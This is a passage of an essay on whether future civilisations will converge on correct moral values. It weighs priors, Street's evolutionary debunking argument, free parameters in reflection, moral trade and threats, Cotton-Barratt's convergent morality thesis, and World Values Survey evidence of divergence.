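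| The decisive event happens this century, by Ord's rule counted in centuries | 1 in 2,002 |
| The same, counted in lives | 1 in 20 or 1 in 40 |
| We are among the million most influential people from now on, with a 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last | about 1 in 77,000 |

### Choosing a prior and updating from one

The people in this dispute know much the same facts, yet their priors range from one in 20 to one in 10<sup>18</sup>. This is partly because they make different claims, and partly because some include our early position in the prior while others add it later as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior either way, as long as we count each fact exactly once. An extremely small prior is therefore not alarming in itself if it leaves out something that everyone knows.

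It is safer to start from a prior that already includes what we know. Starting from all the arrangements of matter, at about 525 bits below even odds, would require an enormous update on the existence of people who reason about what is good. A 2 per cent error in the number of bits would change the odds by a factor of more than a thousand. Starting from a civilisation of such people avoids having to estimate that update.

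Lewis recommended something similar for the hinge of history, which was to begin with an overall judgement based on everything we know and treat the argument from small shares as a reason to lower it. MacAskill agreed. On that approach, value fragility can still make someone less hopeful about the future, but it does not set the starting point.

Someone who is unsure which prior to use can take a weighted average of several, but the weights have to reflect the evidence too. Suppose the choice is between Ord's rule, counted in centuries, and a model that spreads the decisive event evenly over a million centuries. If we give them equal weight today, the event has a probability of about one in 4,000 in the coming century. If we give them equal weight at the origin of our species, the 2,000 centuries since then without the event make Ord's rule much less likely, and the probability is only about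 one in 800,000. Ord acknowledged that he had mixed the priors in the first way, and that the second might be better.

We should also check how much weight to give the base rate argument, which assumes that every arrangement of matter is equally likely (*A*). The first city and the first aeroplane were overwhelming evidence against this assumption, so even someone who began 95 per cent confident in *A* should now almost completely reject it. The forecast then depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of moral convergence if *A* is false.

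## The evidence for and against moral convergence

The fourth premise of the base rate argument is that we have no evidence strong enough to overcome the base rate. Without the assumption that all arrangements of matter are equally likely, we no longer need 525 bits of evidence, so likelihood ratios of two or three to one begin to matter. The evidence includes reasons to think that a process would steer civilisations towards the good, and observations about how moral views have changed so far.

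### If there are moral truths

Moral realism, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defines it in *Debate*, is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If careful thought tends to reveal such truths, civilisations with very different histories might reach the same moral views, just as they would presumably discover the same prime numbers.

Experience could have a similar effect. *Should we expect moral convergence?* favours a view on which people who have certain experiences can see that those experiences are good. If they also want to do the right thing, they will see that this involves creating more such experiences. Future people who care about morality and try a wide variety of experiences would therefore converge. But the paper also says that this is probably wrong.

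Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that moral realism makes people more likely to share moral beliefs but less likely to act on them. If the moral truth does not depend on what we want, it may require things we find strange or repellent. Internalists hold that believing stealing is wrong necessarily makes a person at least somewhat averse to stealing, and externalists deny this. On either view, a whole society could go wrong in the same way as the immortal dictator. If internalists are right, people might avoid learning the truth because believing it would motivate them. If externalists are right, people might learn it and not care.

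WAM-convergence also requires people to want to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting to do good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she wants to do good *de re* instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't count this attitude, because someone who has it would not change course when moral reflection turned up something unexpected. They think few people today behave as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

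Some invented numbers show how these obstacles combine. Suppose realism is true, and there is a 60 per cent chance that most powerful people eventually believe the moral truth, a 40 per cent chance that they then act on it, and a 50 per cent chance that nothing else prevents a good outcome. The chance of success is then 12 per cent, which is discouraging but only about three bits below even odds.

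### Street's coincidence argument

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that evolved creatures would have values anywhere near such truths. "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection greatly influenced what we value. We think it is good to survive, look after our children and return favours, and ancestors with these attitudes left more descendants. Darwin imagined that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

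Street asks realists how these evolutionary pressures were related to moral truth. If they were unrelated, our values could have ended up close to the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who look after their children have more surviving descendants whether or not looking after children is good, so moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

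We would feel equally sure that we should care for our children whether or not this matched an independent moral truth, so our confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a match.

A leading reply is that evolution gave us general intelligence, which we then used to discover moral truths. *Morality isn't objective* quotes a realist who makes this reply and compares moral knowledge to knowledge of logic and mathematics. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because people can prove that there are infinitely many primes even though being able to prove this never helped our ancestors have more children.

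Street had anticipated this kind of reply. Moral reflection tests some value judgements against others, and if evolution distorted all of them, comparing them may not remove the distortion. The reply works only if moral reasoning can correct its starting points. If it can, intelligent species with very different evolutionary histories should tend to agree about morality. We cannot test this prediction because we know of only one species that reflects on morality.

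Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. This removes the coincidence, because our attitudes then help set the standard. But it creates another difficulty for convergence, since different people may have different standards.

### Free parameters

On the simplest view of this kind, one outcome is morally better than another, for you, if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that society comes to share your present preferences. Society could not come to share everyone's preferences, because people want different things. Each person, for example, cares especially about not going hungry themselves.

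A more sophisticated view appeals to the preferences you would have after ideal reflection. An early reader of *Should we expect moral convergence?* found that philosophers disagree about whether these preferences would be the same for everyone. Michael Smith thinks that claims about what we have reason to do are true only if the desires of fully rational people would converge, and he is somewhat confident that they would. David Lewis left the question open. David Sobel thinks convergence is unlikely but still accepts a view based on ideal reflection.

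Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is one correct way to idealise a person's preferences, and the notes express the same doubt. A single correct way would be the kind of objective standard that people adopt these views to avoid. But if everyone chooses their own way to reflect, they may choose very different ones. Some people will give up a cherished intuition to make their views consistent, and others would rather live with a contradiction. They may also disagree about which arguments are persuasive, how much simplicity matters, and how far they are willing to move from what they believe now.

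Moorhouse and MacAskill call open choices like these free parameters, and they find many more in the content of ethics. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want to create as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, including many that no human has ever had. People who are not utilitarians face further choices about what makes a life go well, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and exactly how much of one good thing makes up for the loss of another.

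Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to produce moral convergence, which they compare to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

Suppose ethics leaves 20 questions open, and two people who reflect separately have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. If each question instead has four equally attractive answers, they will do so about one time in a trillion. The chance of full agreement therefore depends on how strongly something pulls the two people towards the same answers.

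The number of possible experiences doesn't determine how likely people are to converge on one, just as the number of possible arrangements of matter doesn't determine how likely a good one is. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place. More than half chose Grand Central Station, out of countless possible places, because they shared so much knowledge about the city. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also need their claim that, without moral truths, nothing comparable would lead people to pick the same unfamiliar experience as the best. That claim is plausible for experiences that human tastes never evolved to compare, but less so for questions closer to ordinary life, such as whether cruelty is bad.

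*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes the same issue without assuming that moral truths exist or that they don't. As people come to understand the world differently, they have to reformulate their values in new terms. Very similar values might end up far apart if the result depends on the details of the reformulation, or very different values might end up close together because they turn out to concern different aspects of one underlying thing. The post treats these outcomes as two ends of a spectrum, which it labels anti-realism and realism. Someone who finds talk of moral truth confusing can still form a view about convergence by predicting where reflection will lead.

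### Better advice and greater wealth

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect future people to have advice from superintelligent AI, which could let each person run billions of simulations of their own reflection from different starting points. Good advice could resolve the many present disagreements that are about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and others that come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out.

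But people with different starting points and different ideas about how to reflect might reach very different moral views without making any mistakes. They might also decline the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and future people might ask only how to achieve the goals they already have. In another example from the Forethought essay, you are choosing a birthday present for your partner. You suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no justification for putting your partner's interests ahead of anyone else's, but you would probably still buy the present.

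Superintelligent advice is therefore better evidence for future agreement about facts than about values. We can easily imagine a world where people get excellent advice but their moral views don't converge.

We can partly test the argument that great wealth will lead people to spend mostly on moral goods by looking at how much billionaires give away. They own about $16 trillion. If they earn a real return of 5 per cent, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This counts somewhat against the argument, although billionaires are still very poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy.

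### Competition

Values can also spread without anyone changing their mind, if the people who hold them grow richer or more numerous. This might favour altruists, because someone who wants to help future people has a reason to save, while most people care less about the distant future than about the present. If a group of patient altruists owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent, the group will own about 57 per cent after 500 years.

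However, patience is compatible with almost any goal. A patient fanatic or miser would do just as well, so the process favours long-term planning much more than good values. It also takes centuries, and people may make the most important decisions before it finishes.

Competition can also produce a world that hardly anyone wanted. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win territory from hunter-gatherers, who had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have wanted the change, but nobody was in a position to choose or prevent it.

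Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that give an advantage. Groups could coordinate closely enough to restrain one another. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least:

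P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given both)

Assadi does not defend particular numbers. If each safeguard has a 40 per cent chance of existing when the previous ones do not, the chance that none exists is about 22 per cent. For that to fall below 1 per cent, each safeguard would need a chance of nearly 80 per cent. Assadi defines an evolutionary future by how it comes about, not by its value, so it could turn out well. But it would be a form of power convergence, and the winning preferences would be correct only by luck.

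Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several "blockers" that could spoil the future even if nearly everyone would have agreed about ethics after enough reflection. These include competition, early decisions that later generations cannot reverse, and the spread of false ideas that are unusually good at winning converts and discouraging doubt.

### Partial convergence and moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade as a route to a good future. In their scenario, only a minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct moral view and want to use most of their resources to act on it. This minority might still get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else.

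They compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because few of their owners care about them as much as he does. Moral trade works the same way. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

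The gains could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill as much space as possible with happy lives. If the utilitarians get the other 20 billion or so accessible galaxies, both groups will have nearly everything they want. Two groups can also sometimes share the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other values wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise.

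Trade works much less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for a different, highly specific purpose. People who agree that worship is supremely important but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in 100 of those who want practically unlimited resources. If those people could not trade profitably with each other, the altruists would be left with about 1 per cent of the disputed resources, and they might disagree among themselves about how to use that share.

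Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Even if people carry out only a few such threats, the damage could be great if bad things are much worse than good things are good. Suppose people use 95 per cent of resources well and 5 per cent to carry out threats, and each unit of resources spent on threats cancels the good done by ten others. The future is then worth only 45 per cent as much as the best possible future, which is too little to count as mostly great. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own to people who do.

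Trade also requires that some people with the correct view have power. A small ruling group might include none of them, and a majority could ban what a minority values most. For these reasons, Moorhouse and MacAskill do not conclude that a mostly-great future is likely, even with trade.

Will MacAskill estimates that, if we survive, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible. This estimate reflects both the promise and the dangers of partial convergence and trade. In his summary of the essay, he says that these are enough to put the figure comfortably above 1 per cent, at least if we set aside the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering.

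The estimate is an expected value, not a probability of moral convergence. It could describe a future that is certain to achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value, or one with a small chance of achieving nearly all of it. But it does limit the probability that MacAskill can consistently assign to WAM-convergence. The essay assumes that WAM-convergence would lead to a mostly-great future, worth at least 50 per cent of the best. If the expected value is at most 10 per cent, and other futures are not bad on balance, the probability of WAM-convergence is at most 20 per cent. It must be lower than that, because some of the expected value comes from trade.

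### The convergent morality thesis

Owen Cotton-Barratt is much more optimistic. In a post that Aldred (2024) recommends in *Long Reflection Reading List*, he defends what he calls the convergent morality thesis, which holds that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would want approximately the same things after ideal reflection. He gives the thesis a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, though he says the figure is not robust.

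He offers three intuitions as support. People who reflect on ethics often reach their conclusions through arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. When intelligent people have thought about a question for a long time, he is more inclined to move towards their views than away from them. And if he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care more about whether they would try hard to find out what is right than about what they believe now.

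The last two intuitions mainly show that Cotton-Barratt already expects reflection to lead somewhere good. Like our reaction to news of an extremely good universe, they indicate what someone believes but add little evidence for it. The first intuition is also weak evidence, because a person whose views drifted at random, through steps that each seemed persuasive, might have the same experience of progress.

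One reader of the post replied that these intuitions show only that humans share some moral assumptions and methods of argument. Our tendency to conform could explain much of the overlap, in which case we should not expect to agree with societies we have never met. Aldred also recommends a comment by Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts against moral realism. Gloor accepts that there will be some convergence but thinks people often overstate it. He thinks the strongest version, that everyone who wants to do the most good would reach the same view after ideal reflection, is almost certainly false.

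Cotton-Barratt himself considers an important objection. One society might ultimately value paperclips and another staples. Both might forbid theft, because a society without theft can make more of either. They would then agree about much of everyday morality but still want completely different universes. If human morality is also a mixture of rules that any society would discover and goals peculiar to us, agreement about the rules is no evidence of agreement about the goals.

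He suspects that our morality began as a way to produce more humans but has outgrown that purpose. If so, he sees three possibilities:

| What ideal reflection would lead to | Cotton-Barratt's probability |
|---|---|
| Each human ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans agree, but other kinds of mind do not agree with them | 15% |
| Humans agree with one another and with some alien minds | 45% |

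Only the last row clearly supports the convergent morality thesis, and its 45 per cent is well below 75. The other 30 points would have to come mostly from another route he mentions, in which minds that never meet reach a kind of bargain by reasoning about what the others would do. For the figures to be consistent, such bargaining would have to succeed in more than half of the cases where ordinary reflection fails. One reader objected that a bargain isn't convergence, since people who wanted the same things wouldn't need one. The 45 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to moral convergence.

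The 45 per cent applies to a thesis about what minds would want after ideal reflection. Moral convergence also requires real civilisations to reflect well enough and adopt what they find. If the chance of this is one in four, the probability of convergence falls to about 11 per cent. Much of the apparent gap between Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill may therefore exist because they are assessing different claims.

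They also agree that the middle possibility is the least likely. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is unnecessarily complicated, because it requires human minds to be much closer to one another than to other minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if the target is very small, shared human nature cannot guide everyone to it. Something about the world itself would have to, and that would probably guide other kinds of mind as well.

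Several of these writers suggest acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad. If no two people's values would agree, most of us can do little to bring about what we would ultimately want, so our choices matter more if values do converge. *Should we expect moral convergence?* mentions a similar argument, that things only really matter if there are moral truths that motivate those who grasp them, so we should act as if there are. These may be good reasons to give one possibility more weight in our decisions, but they have no bearing on how probable it is. Counting them as evidence would be like thinking a horse is more likely to win because the payout is larger.

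### Present agreement

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but they could agree on this without their values converging, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With far better technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second would regard that as a disaster.

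We would therefore expect agreement about health even if values never converged. Suppose the probability of this agreement is 95 per cent if moral convergence is true and 90 per cent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the agreement provides less than a tenth of a bit of evidence for convergence.

People also have practical reasons to share their neighbours' views, or at least to say that they do. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This kind of pressure can produce sincere agreement in a few generations, whether or not the winning view is correct.

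Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done very little moral reflection. If two walkers set off from the same place in directions that differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, we can't infer from how close our moral views are now whether they will converge or diverge as we reflect more.

It would be more informative to know whether people who reflect more disagree less. Moral philosophers, whom the notes cite as an example of how differently people reflect, are an obvious group to look at. Their continuing disagreement is fairly weak evidence against convergence. Bostrom has suggested that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, even a lifetime of human reflection completes only a small,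 early part of the process.

### Moral progress

Moral change could be stronger evidence than agreement at one moment. Huemer argued in 2016 that it supports realism. Over the last few centuries, many societies have moved towards what he calls liberalism, which involves recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. They have abolished slavery, given women the vote and stopped treating torture as routine. These changes have mostly gone in the same direction across very different cultures. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this.

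Nathan Cofnas, another philosopher, replies that two processes unconnected with moral truth explain the trend better. People pursued their own interests, and over time this created social conditions in which empathy could grow. If Cofnas is right, we would see much the same history whether or not liberal values were correct, so the history provides little evidence that they are. A realist who thinks moral truths are truths about what it is rational for self-interested people to do might still welcome his explanation. But it would give us no reason to expect progress on questions where progress would serve nobody's interests.

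Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest further explanations. Liberal values may have spread in one great wave that could easily have been different, for instance if China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may also help industrial economies grow, in which case their advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

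*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a general trend towards agreement is not enough to support realism without historical evidence that people came to agree for the right reasons. A reader of *Should we expect moral convergence?* similarly noted that past convergence is evidence for future convergence only if it came from factors that many societies shared independently, and not from societies influencing one another.

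Moral changes are much stronger evidence of convergence when societies make them independently. Suppose a society is twice as likely to abolish slavery if moral truth attracts people as it is if moral truth doesn't. Ten societies that abolished it independently would give a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to one. If nine of them acted under pressure from the tenth, the ratio would be close to two to one. Many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade because of pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan adopted democracy after losing a war. Much better evidence would be a moral change that people made against their own interests, and that happened separately in places with little contact.

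Our own values are also a poor measure of moral progress, because we learned them from the same history we are judging. We were bound to find that history had moved towards them. If it had moved towards other values, we would probably have called that progress too. The impression of progress therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one, even if the progress is real.

The record looks worse by other standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the average American woman had continued to have at least four children, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian could regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, may also cancel out the gains in human wellbeing.

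### Surveys of values

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their moral, religious and political views since 1981. Its data show that as societies industrialise and then move towards knowledge work, people tend to become more secular and value self-expression more. This suggests that countries' values might grow more alike as they all become richer.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values are converging, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries across seven rounds of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in every round. For each question, they calculated the average answer in each country and measured how much these averages varied between countries.

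The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and obedience: by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for whether euthanasia is justifiable, and 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in children. The main cause was a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The table shows some of the study's examples, with justifiability on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

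| Question | Country | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia | 39% yes | 18% yes |
| | Pakistan | 32% yes | 49% yes |
| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Wealth alone does not explain these differences. Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, yet the gap between their attitudes to homosexuality grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev also found that values converged among neighbouring countries while diverging worldwide.

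The countries in the survey changed from round to round, which could have created a false trend. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with only the countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five rounds, and still found divergence. But the divergence was small and slowed over time. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

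These results are evidence against the claim that the world's values are already converging, but weaker evidence about where values will end up. If all countries were moving toward the same values at different speeds, the gaps between them would widen before they closed. For example, Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience is harder to explain this way, because Australia was placing less emphasis on it.

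Suppose that four decades of divergence would have a 50 per cent chance of occurring if moral views eventually converge, and a 70 per cent chance if they don't. Someone who thought convergence was 10 per cent likely should then lower that to about 7 per cent. A larger change would be hard to justify, since four decades is a tiny part of the period in question, and most people who answer surveys have not spent years reflecting on their answers. We also can't infer from their views on divorce and obedience what they would conclude about how many people should exist, or which experiences are worth filling a galaxy with.
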